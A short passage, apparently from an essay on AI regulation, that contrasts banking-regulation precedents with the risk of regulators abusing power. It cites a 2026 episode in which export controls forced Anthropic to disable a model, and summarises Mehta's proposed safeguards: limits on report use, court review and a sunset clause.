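The banking cases also mostly concern regulators that were too lenient, and they offer less guidance on regulators that abuse their power. Thomas recounts that in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, then lifted them after informal negotiations. Mehta warns that officials could use safety reports to spy on developers' work or punish companies that had fallen out of favour. Mehta's remedies include legal limits on how officials may use the reports, a right to challenge officials' decisions in court, and an expiry date after which the system would end unless lawmakers renewed it.
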